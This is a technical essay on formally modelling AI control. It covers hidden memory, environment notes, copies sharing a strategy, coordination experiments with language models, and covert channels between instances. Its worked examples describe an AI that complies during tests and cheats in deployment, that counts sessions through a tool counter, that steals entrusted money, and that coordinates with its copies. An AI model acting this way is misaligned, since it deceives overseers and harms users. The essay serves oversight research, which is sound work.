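| a private note, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. The retrieval memories store and look up details of the conversation, so they rarely contain a secret that the model never wrote down. The private note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what keeping all the private reasoning required. One model, Qwen3 32B, did badly at the hidden illness game even with a private note, and often gave the illness away without one. Branching after two, six or eight turns instead of four gave similar results for the one model and game the team tried.

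Commercial products had the same problem in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had chosen "galaxy" as its word. When the player asked for an A, it reasoned as if the word were "jungle" and answered that there was no A.

#### What the theorem leaves open

A public-only agent can still keep a secret by working it out again each time. Suppose a host always uses the word "planet" when someone proposes Hangman. Its replies all fit "planet", and the transcript leaves other words possible, so it meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them. The proof rules out a secret that can differ between two runs with the same transcript, such as one drawn at random and held privately. It doesn't cover this host, because it assumes that the secret could have been either of two words while the agent's reply probabilities stayed the same.

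An untrusted model may well be able to work out its plan to misbehave afresh. For example, "comply in the first ten sessions and cheat in the eleventh" requires no secret choice, because the rule can be in the model's weights and a public transcript shows how many sessions there have been. The overseer can read the transcript too, but can't learn the rule from it.

The experiment gives some evidence that models settle on the same secrets. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" far more often than any other word, and Baldelli and colleagues note that a model which always picked the most probable token would choose the same secret whenever the prompt was the same. GPT-OSS 120B also passed the hidden illness game 50% of the time with one of the retrieval memories, although nothing in that memory's design keeps a secret. This may be because the model often chose the same illness, sarcoidosis, but the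 experiment did not test that. In Hangman the preference for "planet" didn't help much, since the model passed only 12% of the time without a private note. The models were only asked to play a game, so these results are weak evidence about what a model could do if it were trained to repeat its choices.

Even a plan drawn at random requires no private memory if the overseer sees only one run. Suppose one host privately draws a word and answers truthfully. A second, public-only host can choose each answer with the same probability that the first host would, given the transcript so far. Each possible transcript then has the same probability under both hosts. This is a case of *Kuhn's theorem* in game theory, which says that an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can match any mixed strategy (a plan drawn at the start) with a behavioural one (a random choice at each step). So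 against a given overseer, an untrusted AI that can read the whole transcript can do as much harm in one run as it could with a private notebook.

Forking reveals the difference because it produces several continuations of the same conversation, and an improviser chooses separately in each branch and soon contradicts itself. If the five candidates were the only possible words and equally likely, an improviser that confirmed each with probability 1/5 would pass with probability 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 8%, which is within the range of the models that had only the transcript in Hangman. An overseer who can save a conversation and resume it several times can therefore test whether the AI is relying on a private random choice, but not whether it is following a fixed rule.

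In a game structure, a private note is a state variable that only the AI observes, and a public note is one that the overseer also observes. The overseer's strategy may depend on a public note, so making the AI's memory public can help the overseer even if the AI remembers as much as before. If the company deletes the AI's private reasoning after every turn, the modeller can leave out the private variable. The AI still recalls everything in the transcript, so it can count its sessions if the transcript carries over from one to the next.

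## Accounting for memory stored in the environment

An AI that retains nothing internally can still leave information in the world and read it later. This *environment memory* is easy to miss in strategic logic. A memoryless strategy can depend only on the current observation, but that observation may include a note the AI wrote an hour earlier.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, illustrate memory stored in the environment with a cart that drives between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart recognises both ends, but the places in between look alike and it cannot see whether it is carrying a load. A deterministic memoryless strategy fails because it sends the cart in the same direction from the middle whether the cart is full or empty. Adding a bit that the cart can set, clear and see solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at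 the unloading point and clears it at the loading point. It drives towards the loading point while the bit is set and towards the unloading point while it is clear. The strategy is still memoryless because each choice depends only on what the cart sees now, including the bit.

### The b-bit construction

The same idea works for any game structure. Suppose the AI can write b bits and read them later. The modeller builds an enlarged structure as follows:

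- A state is a pair (s, m), where s is a state of the original structure and m is one of the 2ᵇ possible contents of the bits. At the start, the contents are m₀.
- The AI's move is a pair (a, m′), where a is an ordinary action and m′ is what the AI writes.
- The next state is (s′, m′), where s′ is the state that the original rule δ gives for a and the other agents' actions.
- The AI observes (obs(s), m).
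- Labels such as *harm* depend only on s.

A memoryless strategy in this structure can do exactly what a machine with up to 2ᵇ memory states can do in the original one. The proof is short:

1. Take such a machine, with output rule G and update rule T. Give each memory state its own bit string, and give the starting state m₀.
2. Define the memoryless strategy σ(o, m) = (G(m, o), T(m, o)). It is uniform, because it depends only on what the AI observes.
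3. At the start, the bits match the machine's memory state. Whenever they match, σ chooses the machine's action and writes the machine's next memory state, so they match again at the next step.
4. If the other agents behave the same way, both versions of the AI therefore pass through the same states s. Either both force harm or neither does.

The converse also holds. A memoryless strategy in the enlarged structure prescribes an action and new contents for each observation, and these are the output and update rules of a machine with 2ᵇ memory states.

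Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) prove the equivalent result for models with probabilities in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*. Their machines may randomise both the action and the memory update, so the result also applies to the chance of harm. In the test-then-deploy example, one writable bit raises the greatest chance of harm from 0.22 to 0.27, and two bits raise it to 0.64, the same as for an AI that counts its sessions.

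### When the imitation works

The bits have to persist until the AI reads them. If the company erases them after every session, the AI can use them within a session but starts each new session with m₀. The AI also has to be able to read them. A log that it can write to but not read does not change its observation, so its strategy cannot depend on the log's contents.

The proof also assumes that nobody else overwrites the bits. If users sometimes delete the AI's notes, the AI may no longer be able to *force* harm, because that requires success in every run. But occasional deletion alone does not make harm preventable, since the AI's plan may still work in a run where the notes survive. The overseer can rely on deletion only if the overseer's own strategy always deletes the notes or the rules of the system guarantee their deletion.

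It also matters whether the agent can write to memory while it acts. Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to add L bits of memory. The simpler way is to add actions that each change one bit, but then writing takes a step in which the agent does nothing else. The other is to combine every ordinary action with every possible memory content, which lets the agent write while it acts but multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ. The construction above uses combined actions. With separate write actions, the AI can imitate only some machines step for step. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) accordingly treats external memory as a finite machine with extra constraints.

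In the test-then-deploy example, treating writing as a separate action would give the wrong result. The AI has one move per session, so it could not both comply and leave a note, although a real session has enough steps for both. If the model compresses a session into one move, that move should include whatever the AI can write during the session.

### How few marks are enough

Memory helps agents with perfect information only up to a fixed limit. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking* (2017) studies a logic in which one coalition can pursue several temporal goals at once, as in the earlier formula ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩(X live ∧ F test). If each coalition operator applies to at most k basic goals, then 3ᵏ − 2ᵏ memory states give agents the full power of perfect recall, whatever the size of the structure. One goal requires only one memory state, which is equivalent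 to having no memory. Two goals require at most five states, which fit into three bits, and three goals require at most 19, which fit into five bits.

Under imperfect information there is no such limit, since an AI that sees only "a session" needs another memory state for each additional compulsory test. But research on mazes shows that even a few marks can then help a great deal. In this research, a maze is a finite connected part of a square grid, and the explorer is a finite machine that sees only its immediate surroundings. *Graph Exploration* (2024) recounts that Budach proved no such machine can explore every maze, however many memory states it has. Blum and Kozen then showed that a machine can do it with two pebbles that it can put down and pick up again. *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (2023) reports that two cooperating machines can also do it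 without pebbles, and that seven pebbles are enough for one machine even if the maze is infinite.

Two pebbles can achieve more than any fixed internal memory because their positions also carry information. A pebble that could be in any of 1,000 places has 1,000 possible states, almost as many as ten bits, although the machine has to find the pebble to read its position. A modeller should therefore count the values a variable can take, not the number of objects. For example, a single ticket that the AI can move between 1,000 folders should be modelled as a variable with 1,000 values rather than as one bit.

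The number of pebbles needed also grows very slowly for more general networks. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) proves that an explorer with a fixed amount of memory needs on the order of log log n distinguishable pebbles to explore every network of up to n unlabelled junctions, and that this many are enough. For a billion junctions, log₂ log₂ n is about 5, but the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number of pebbles.

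### Whether an AI would learn to use them

These results show that a suitable strategy exists, but an AI might not find it. Peshkin and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on the cart problem with one bit of memory, and in most runs both found the shortest route. When the team added a second loading point that the cart had to avoid, only one of the algorithms reliably came close to the best solution. *The act of remembering* (2020) reports worse results on another small task, where the agent only had to record whether gravity was on or off. Neither of the two algorithms tested learned to use a single bit consistently. One reason the paper gives is that the agent can change the bit regardless of what has happened and so mislead itself.

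A safety argument can't rely on this difficulty. The learners were small and were trained from scratch, whereas current language models already write and use notes. The claim that harm is preventable also covers every strategy the AI could follow, including those that training would be unlikely to produce.

Agents can also benefit from traces that nobody intended as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some different observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. When she sees the fold again, she knows she has seen the page unfolded before, whether or not she remembers it. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be left out of the history without losing information about what the agent will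 observe next.

In experiments by Martin and colleagues, simple learning agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, seeing only the nine cells around them. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights that could not. But the visible path also showed the agent where to go, so this result combines memory with guidance. Another experiment is closer to environment memory because the path formed as the agent interacted with the grid. It also gave evidence that visible traces can replace internal capacity, although the agents had no separate action for taking notes. It is therefore not enough for a modeller to look only for things labelled "memory".

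### The variable inventory

Before assuming that an AI is memoryless, the modeller should list every variable that it can affect and later observe:

1. Start with the AI's actions and write down everything they can change, including indirect effects. For example, a report by the AI may lead an employee to open a ticket.
2. Keep each variable that could affect a later observation by the AI or one of its copies. The influence may again be indirect.
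3. For each remaining variable, find out when it resets. It may last for one session, for all of one user's sessions, or until somebody deletes it.
4. Add the variable to the state and to the AI's observation, or write down why it is safe to leave out.

For the company in the running example, the list might begin like this:

| Variable | How the AI affects it | When the AI may see it again | What would justify leaving it out |
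|---|---|---|---|
| Files | It creates or edits them | When it opens the folder | The company restores a clean copy before every session |
| Tickets | Its work opens, closes or moves them | When it reads the queue | No later session can read the queue |
| Logs | Each tool call adds an entry | When a tool shows the log or an entry number | Neither the log nor its length ever reaches the AI |
| Its own earlier outputs | It writes them | When the software puts them back into its input | Each session's input contains only new material |
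| The overseer's decisions | Its behaviour may lead to a retest | When the next task arrives | Nothing; the overseer's strategy already includes them |

The third row includes the length of the log because a number can carry information even if the AI never sees the entries. The fourth includes product features such as saved chat memories, which differ by account and settings.

This inventory needs more than a description of the language model. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys memory inside the model and deliberately excludes memory that surrounding software provides. However, it describes some recent designs that update part of the model's parameters during use, which a list of files and logs would miss. If a company deploys such a model, the modeller also has to find out whether those updates survive the session.

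Each reason for leaving a variable out needs its own evidence. Isolation between instances, for example, can fail. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the unauthorised communication in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "The instances are isolated" therefore belongs on the list of assumptions, and a cautious modeller would also run the check without that assumption.

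Including every variable in full is rarely practical. A file of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so including it would multiply the number of states by 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. If only this AI writes to the file, the modeller can leave it out and give the AI perfect recall instead. By the b-bit construction, a finite machine can do anything the AI could do with the file, and so can an agent with perfect recall. If an overseer or another instance also writes to the file, perfect recall may not be enough, because the AI could read something there that it had never observed, and the modeller then has to include that information in the AI's observations.

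### A two-bit call counter

An illustration worked out from the definitions shows how leaving out a small variable can reverse a verdict. Suppose the AI in the test-then-deploy example is deterministic and keeps nothing between sessions. In every session it calls a tool once, and the tool displays a two-bit counter of earlier calls, which nobody designed as memory for the AI. The counter reads 0 in the first session, 1 in the second and 2 in the third.

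The company wants to show that harm is preventable. If the modeller leaves out the counter, the AI again has only two plans, always comply and always cheat. Including the counter lets the AI choose whether to comply or cheat for each reading.

| Overseer's procedure | Harmful plan if the model omits the counter | Harmful plan if the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| no test | always cheat | cheat at 0 |
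| one test | none | comply at 0, cheat at 1 |
| two tests | none | comply at 0 and 1, cheat at 2 |

If the structure omits the counter, the checker reports that harm is preventable, because one test is enough. That claim is false in the real system, which contains the counter. Rerunning the check won't reveal the mistake, since the verdict is correct for the structure the modeller supplied. The modeller can find it only by comparing the structure with the system.

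The AI needs the counter's second bit to tell deployment from the first test. With only one bit, the counter would return to 0 in the third session, and the overseer could prevent harm by running both tests. To pass the first test, the AI would have to comply when the counter is at 0, so it would also comply in deployment.

Resetting the counter to 0 before every session makes the original verdict correct again. Starting it from a random value does not, because an AI that cheats only at 2 still does harm after one test if the counter happened to start at 1. A random start does make harm less likely. With the example's probabilities of zero, one and two tests, and all four starting values equally likely, the AI's best plan is to cheat at two consecutive readings, such as 0 and 1. This succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 64% if the counter always starts at 0.

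Leaving out a variable often makes a model more cautious. If the modeller drops a variable that determines which events are possible and allows every event it might have permitted, the model gains runs. A safety claim that holds for all the model's runs then also holds for the real system. But dropping a variable that the AI can see makes states it could tell apart indistinguishable. If the formula limits the AI to uniform strategies, the checker then leaves out plans that treat those states differently. This problem does not arise for ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe, where the AI is an unrestricted opponent. In this example, that formula is false with or without the counter.

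## Binding copies of a model to one strategy

Two instances of a model that leave no notes for each other may still act alike, because they run on the same weights. This helps an untrusted model if a harmful plan needs several copies to make the same choice, but hinders it if one copy has to behave well under test while another misbehaves in real use. Strategic logic treats copies as separate agents, each with its own strategy, unless the modeller binds them to one strategy.

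### One variable for all copies

Suppose the company in the test-then-deploy example starts a new instance for every session. Instance T₁ acts in test 1, T₂ in test 2 and L in live. All three are deterministic and see only "a session". In ATL, ⟨⟨T₁, T₂, L⟩⟩F harm is true because T₁ and T₂ can comply and L can cheat, which leads to harm however many tests the overseer runs. None of the three needs to know whether it is in a test, since each has its own strategy and acts in only one kind of session, so modelling them as separate agents has the same effect as telling each copy its role.

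Strategy Logic can avoid this by binding one variable to several agents. For an overseer facing n copies, the claim that harm is preventable becomes

∃y ∀x (overseer, y)(AI₁, x) … (AIₙ, x) G safe.

If each copy may have a plan of its own, the claim is

∃y ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (overseer, y)(AI₁, x₁) … (AIₙ, xₙ) G safe.

The second formula is harder to satisfy, because the overseer's strategy must also be safe against copies that follow different plans. If it is true, so is the first, and the company doesn't have to claim anything about what the copies share. In the example with T₁, T₂ and L, only the first is true, provided that x ranges over uniform strategies:

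| Question | Separate strategies | One shared uniform strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Can the copies force harm? | yes | no |
| Can the overseer prevent harm? | no | yes, by running at least one test |

The verdicts in the last column are the same as in the earlier model of one deterministic AI without memory. Each copy here may remember everything it has seen, but this doesn't change the verdicts because a new instance has seen only one session.

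Even if real sessions differ, the overseer can use the shared strategy by giving a test copy exactly the input that the deployed copy will receive. If the copies are deterministic, the deployed copy will then do what the test copy did.

### Why sharing also needs uniformity

Beutner and Finkbeiner add sharing to a logic that keeps ATL's brackets. Their HyperATL\*ₛ attaches a *sharing constraint* ξ to a coalition, which is a set of pairs of agents that must follow the same strategy. Both agents in a pair must be inside the coalition or both outside it, so the modeller can also bind opponents to each other. For the overseer and n copies, the formula is

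⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩_ξ π. G safe_π, where ξ contains every pair (AIᵢ, AIⱼ).

Here π names the run that results, and safe_π means that "safe" holds on that run. Because runs have names, a formula can also compare them. Beutner and Finkbeiner's example is a team of robots that should reach a target with one shared strategy as fast as they could with separate ones. Adapted to two copies of an AI, it reads

⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩_ξ π. ⟦AI₁, AI₂⟧ π′. (¬harm_π′) U harm_π.

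This means the copies have a shared plan that causes harm no later than any pair of separate plans could guarantee it. Strategy Logic cannot express this comparison between two runs.

But HyperATL\*ₛ as published assumes that every agent sees the whole state, which can make the sharing constraint ineffective. T₁, T₂ and L can all follow the strategy "comply in test 1 and test 2, cheat in live", which satisfies the constraint and still leads to harm. The model-checking algorithm picks actions at each step instead of whole strategies, and gives agents that share a strategy the same action at that step. The constraint therefore affects only copies that act at the same moment.

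In simple cases, the modeller can rearrange the structure to fit the sharing constraint. If every copy acts once and they all see the same thing, they can all choose in the first state, and the structure can apply each choice later, in that copy's session. T₁, T₂ and L then all comply or all cheat, so the checker correctly finds that they cannot force harm. This works because the overseer is already unrestricted in the formula about whether the copies can force harm. In the formula about what the overseer can guarantee, the same rearrangement would let the overseer see the copies' choices before their sessions.

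In other cases, the uniformity has to come from a different logic. The condition that the modeller wants is

σᵢ(h) = σⱼ(h′) whenever copy i has seen in h exactly what copy j has seen in h′.

For i = j this is ordinary uniformity, and for i ≠ j it is what makes two agents copies.

Strategy Logic with imperfect information comes close. In the notation of *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024), ∃xᵒ introduces a strategy x that depends on the state only through observation o. If o shows just "a session", binding T₁, T₂ and L to x gives the right verdicts. But this logic attaches observations to strategies, so two copies that act at the same time must take the same action, even if their prompts differ. The modeller can fix this by letting copies move in turn, with o showing only the input of the copy whose turn it is. If strategies have recall, x can then depend on the past inputs of all copies, as if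 they shared a transcript. To prevent that, the modeller can store each copy's transcript in the state, let o show only the acting copy's transcript, and allow only memoryless strategies.

A modeller can also state uniformity inside the formula. Uniformity is a *hyperproperty*, a property that relates several runs, because it requires the same action on any two histories that look alike. *Hyper Strategy Logic* can refer to both strategies and runs, so it can express this condition on a suitably extended structure even though its own strategies have perfect information. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) proves that this logic and Strategy Logic with imperfect information can each encode the other, as long as no state formula sits inside a path formula. Model checking is decidable for HyperATL\*ₛ but not for the more expressive *Hyper Strategy Logic*.

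### Invest or steal

An example in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, shows what sharing a strategy costs an AI that can randomise. An AI manages a user's money. It can invest the money, which is worth 1 to the AI, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the AI once in a simulation. If it steals there, it never receives the money and gets 0. The AI cannot tell the simulation from the real decision and doesn't remember having faced it before, so it steals with the same probability p both times. There are three cases:

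- It steals in the simulation, with probability p, and gets 0.
- It invests both times, with probability (1 − p)², and gets 1.
- It invests in the simulation and then steals, with probability (1 − p)p, and gets 3.

Its expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p) = −2p² + p + 1. This is highest at p = 1/4, where the slope, 1 − 4p, is zero and the payoff is 9/8. The AI then steals the money with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19%.

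The same situation can be a game between two agents on one team, one in the simulation and the other in the real world. If the agents know their roles, the simulated one invests, the real one steals, and the team gets 3. To model their ignorance, Tewolde and colleagues assign the roles at random and keep them secret. If the agents steal with probabilities p₁ and p₂, averaging over the two assignments gives the team

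1 + (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 2p₁p₂.

This is greatest when one agent always invests and the other always steals. Half the time the agent that steals is the simulated one and the team gets 0, and half the time it is the real one and the team gets 3, so the average is 3/2. If the agents must also behave alike, p₁ = p₂ = p and the formula is again −2p² + p + 1.

| What the modeller assumes | Best plan | Expected payoff | Chance of theft |
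|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, roles secret | steal with probability 1/4 | 9/8 | 3/16 |
| Separate strategies, roles secret and random | one invests, the other steals | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Separate strategies, roles known | the simulated agent invests, the real one steals | 3 | 1 |

A two-agent model therefore needs both secret random roles and a shared strategy to match the model with one forgetful AI. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no sharp distinction between an absentminded agent, several copies of one agent, and a *symmetric team*, whose interchangeable members must behave alike. Modellers can use whichever version their tool supports, although finding an equilibrium for a symmetric team is computationally hard in general.

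The assumptions also affect how many simulations the user needs. The figures below use the same payoffs but are not published results. With two simulations, an AI with one shared strategy has an expected payoff of (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is greatest at p = 0, so it never steals. Three agents with separate strategies and secret roles expect 1 whether they all invest or exactly one of them steals, so they have no strict reason to invest until there is a third simulation. Agents that know their roles get 3 however many simulations the user runs.

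### What lets copies act differently

Copies that share a strategy can act differently only if their inputs differ or they randomise. If each prompt contains the instance's number i, the shared strategy σ(i, o) can prescribe a different action for every i. It can then imitate any set of separate strategies, so the sharing constraint rules nothing out. In the invest-or-steal example, numbering the two copies without regard to their roles raises the best payoff from 9/8 to 3/2. A company that puts instance numbers, role names or distinct start times into its prompts should therefore model its copies as having separate strategies.

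If the inputs are identical, the copies need independent random draws to differ. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) shows this with the XOR game, in which two players each pick one of two actions and win only if their picks differ. Deterministic copies with the same input always lose, while copies that each toss a coin win half the time. *Position* (2026) calculates that if N copies each pick one of N options at random, the chance that any given copy picks the same option as another approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as N grows.

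*Shared* randomness, such as a coin that all copies can see, lets identical copies match each other while staying unpredictable to others. It doesn't help them differ, because they all see the same result. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues describe a forgetful football player who chooses a direction for a penalty kick twice, once before the whistle and once just before kicking. The shot works only if both choices agree. If she tosses a fresh coin each time, they disagree half the time, and if she always picks left, the goalkeeper can predict it. Choosing one plan at random at the start and following it would solve both problems, but she would need to remember the plan. Two copies that have to match each other against an opponent face the same problem, and a coin that both can see lets them follow the same random plan.

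A role signal sends players different messages from a common source. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) describes a game in which two players each choose to go or defer. If both go, each gets −1, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. In the symmetric equilibrium without a signal, each player tosses a coin to decide and gets 2.5 on average. A signal that randomly tells one player to go and the other to defer raises each player's average to 4, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys.

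*Position* points out that fixed labels work if the best assignment of copies to tasks never changes. But if the best assignment depends on something no single copy observes, the copies cannot reassign themselves without a further signal.

### Focal points and relabelling

Often the copies have to choose the same option. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people manage this without communicating. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say "heads". The prize is the same either way, so the explanation must lie in the labels.

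A *relabelling* renames the options, and it is a symmetry of the game if the payoffs stay the same. A strategy respects the symmetry if it gives equal probability to options that the relabelling exchanges. With heads and tails, only a fair coin toss does so, and two players who each toss a coin match half the time. More generally, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that if n options differ only in their labels, choosing uniformly at random is the only strategy that ignores the labels. Two players who choose this way match with probability 1/n and differ with probability (n − 1)/n.

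Players who ignore labels can still coordinate on a choice that every symmetry of the game leaves in place. In a game from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, two players each pick a colour. If both pick yellow, both blue or both green, each gets 12 points. If both pick red, each gets 10, and if they pick different colours, they get nothing. Yellow, blue and green have the same payoffs, so players who ignore labels can only choose among them at random, which yields 12 × 1/3 = 4 points on average. Red is the only colour that every symmetry leaves in place, and choosing it gives both players 10. To get 12, they need another way to single out a colour, and on this point Tewolde and colleagues refer to Schelling and to *Hidden symmetries and focal points* by Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013).

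Any two players who understand the payoffs can therefore settle on red, whereas settling on heads requires players who respond to labels in the same way. Researchers study this problem as *zero-shot coordination*, in which AI agents must cooperate with partners they did not train with. Agents trained in *self-play*, with copies of themselves, may rely on conventions that a new partner doesn't share. Hu and colleagues (2020) and Treutlein and colleagues (2021) apply the relabelling argument to zero-shot coordination.

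Ignoring labels would be too strong an assumption for copies of one model. The copies share conventions because they have the same weights, and a deterministic shared strategy that always picks yellow earns 12. A cautious modeller should therefore assume that copies can match on any option whose label they can all see. To weaken this assumption, the company would have to remove the labels, for example by showing each copy unnamed options in its own random order. In the game structure, nature then picks an order for each copy, and each copy observes only its own order. The strategy "pick the first option" then produces a match with probability 1/n.

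Repeated play can solve the problem even without labels. Tewolde and colleagues give a rule for the three colours worth 12. Both players first choose a colour at random and keep it if they match. Otherwise, each repeats its own last colour or switches to the other player's, with equal probability. The chance that they are still mismatched after round t is 2/3 × (1/2)ᵗ⁻¹, which is about 4% after five rounds. The rule requires each player to see what the other chose, so a modeller who wants to exclude it has to prevent the copies from observing each other's actions.

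### Language models playing against their copies

Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 language models and 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group could give any valid answer, another had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third had to give a different answer from an unseen partner. The *agreement rate* is the chance that two independent players give the same answer.

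| Players | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of a model gave matching answers far more often than people did, but also had more trouble giving different ones. The models adjusted their answers to the task. When asked for a positive number, they said "1" in 5.8% of cases without a reward for matching and in 78.8% with one. Results varied widely between models. When copies had to give different answers, those of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, while those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time.

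Copies had trouble differing even though there were enough valid answers. When the team asked each model to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had no statistically significant effect, but lowering it made copies agree more in all three conditions. Telling the models that they were facing an exact copy made little difference on average, although models that don't reason step by step before answering became better at differing.

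The team collected these data in November 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. A deterministic shared strategy would be a poor description of the models tested, because their copies gave different answers to the same prompt 73% of the time when differing was advantageous. If the shared strategy is randomised, the sharing constraint makes some combinations of actions less likely but doesn't exclude them, as with a single forgetful AI that randomises.

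Models may match each other's choices out of habit, with little reasoning about the partner. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and shuffled the order of the options. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-OSS 120B often wrote a long justification and then picked an arbitrary position, such as the first option in the shuffled list. Copies that follow this rule reliably match only if they see the options in the same order.

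Copies of a model do not always act differently when given different labels. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents running the same language model had to choose targets in a shared scene without exchanging messages. At temperature 0, agents that had to pick different targets never completed the task, whether their prompts were identical or assigned them fixed roles as leader and follower. At a higher temperature, they picked different targets on some steps but did worse on tasks that required the same target. The formal model still has to allow strategies that use the labels.

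Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games against copies of themselves. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst joint result, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. In games between two copies, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of game. Several smaller open models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded the copies for choosing differently, because both copies tended to make the same choice. In games between teams of two or three copies, most of the open models scored below 0 once each copy had three actions to choose from. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost.

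Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any signal or player number that could break the tie. But another commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded different choices, which suggests that some such signal was present. If every pair of different options is rewarded equally, two copies with identical inputs and independent random draws cannot score above 0, because they can do no better than choose uniformly. The experiment queried the two instances as "Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included these numbers, the copies could have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option, Player 2 the second", and a modeller would have to treat them as two agents with separate strategies.

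## Limiting communication between instances

Copies that share a strategy can act differently if they receive different inputs, and one such input can be a message from another copy. The company may not have intended the copies to exchange messages, so the modeller has to decide what could get through. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, posed this question for ordinary software. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing to anyone else. Lampson first observes that such a program must be memoryless, because otherwise it could collect data in one call and pass them to its owner in another.

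A memoryless program can still pass information on through its surroundings. Lampson sorts the possible routes into three kinds: storage that the operating system maintains, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication. The variable inventory from the section on environment memory covers storage. Covert channels are harder to list, and Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

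Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, but he considers this rule impractical. *Masking* is a weaker rule under which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. In a game structure, masking means that the overseer's action sets the next value of the channel variable and the AI's action has no effect on it. If masking requires too many resources, Lampson suggests accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

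A modeller can represent any of these routes as a variable without knowing how the route works. The model only has to specify which instance can affect the variable, which instance can observe it, how many values it can take and how often it can change.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a formal definition of having no channel. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their system is a state machine in which each command by a user may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. To check whether group G interferes with group G′:

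1. Take any finite sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it.
2. Delete every command issued by a member of G.
3. Run the original and the shortened sequence from the same initial state, and compare what each member of G′ sees at the end.
4. If the outputs match for every possible sequence, G does not interfere with G′.

Suppose AI₂ can look up a file that doesn't exist at the start. If AI₁ is noninterfering with AI₂, then AI₂ will always find that the file doesn't exist, whatever AI₁ has done. The definition can also apply to only some commands, so a company could allow AI₁ to influence AI₂ through approved reports and forbid every other influence.

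The definition misses influence that passes through an overseer, which matters for AI oversight. If AI₁ reports to the overseer, who then instructs AI₂, step 2 deletes the reports but leaves the instructions. AI₂ sees the same thing in both sequences, so the check finds no interference, even if the overseer based those instructions on the reports. To include this route, the modeller has to build the overseer's procedure into the machine, so that deleting a report also changes the instruction based on it.

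The definition is too strict for the testing examples. If a copy cheats in a test, the company doesn't start the next one, so the first copy influences what the next one sees, though this influence is intended. The modeller can allow for it by comparing only runs in which the company starts AI₂ and requiring AI₂ to see the same thing in all of them.

### Comparing runs

A checker can tell whether a run is safe by looking at that run alone. But it can't tell from a single run in which AI₂ sees a 1 whether AI₁ sent a message, because that depends on what AI₂ would have seen if AI₁ had acted differently. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, like uniformity. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* likewise says that ruling out undesirable behaviours is enough to define safety properties but not security properties.

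A proof of noninterference may not carry over from a model to the real system. Suppose that in the model, AI₂'s prompt can start with either of two greetings whatever AI₁ did, so AI₂ learns nothing about AI₁'s actions from the greeting. In the real system, the greeting depends on AI₁'s last action. Every run of the real system is also a run of the model, so a proof that all runs are safe still holds. But the proof that AI₂ learns nothing no longer holds, because the real system lacks some of the runs that made the greeting uninformative.

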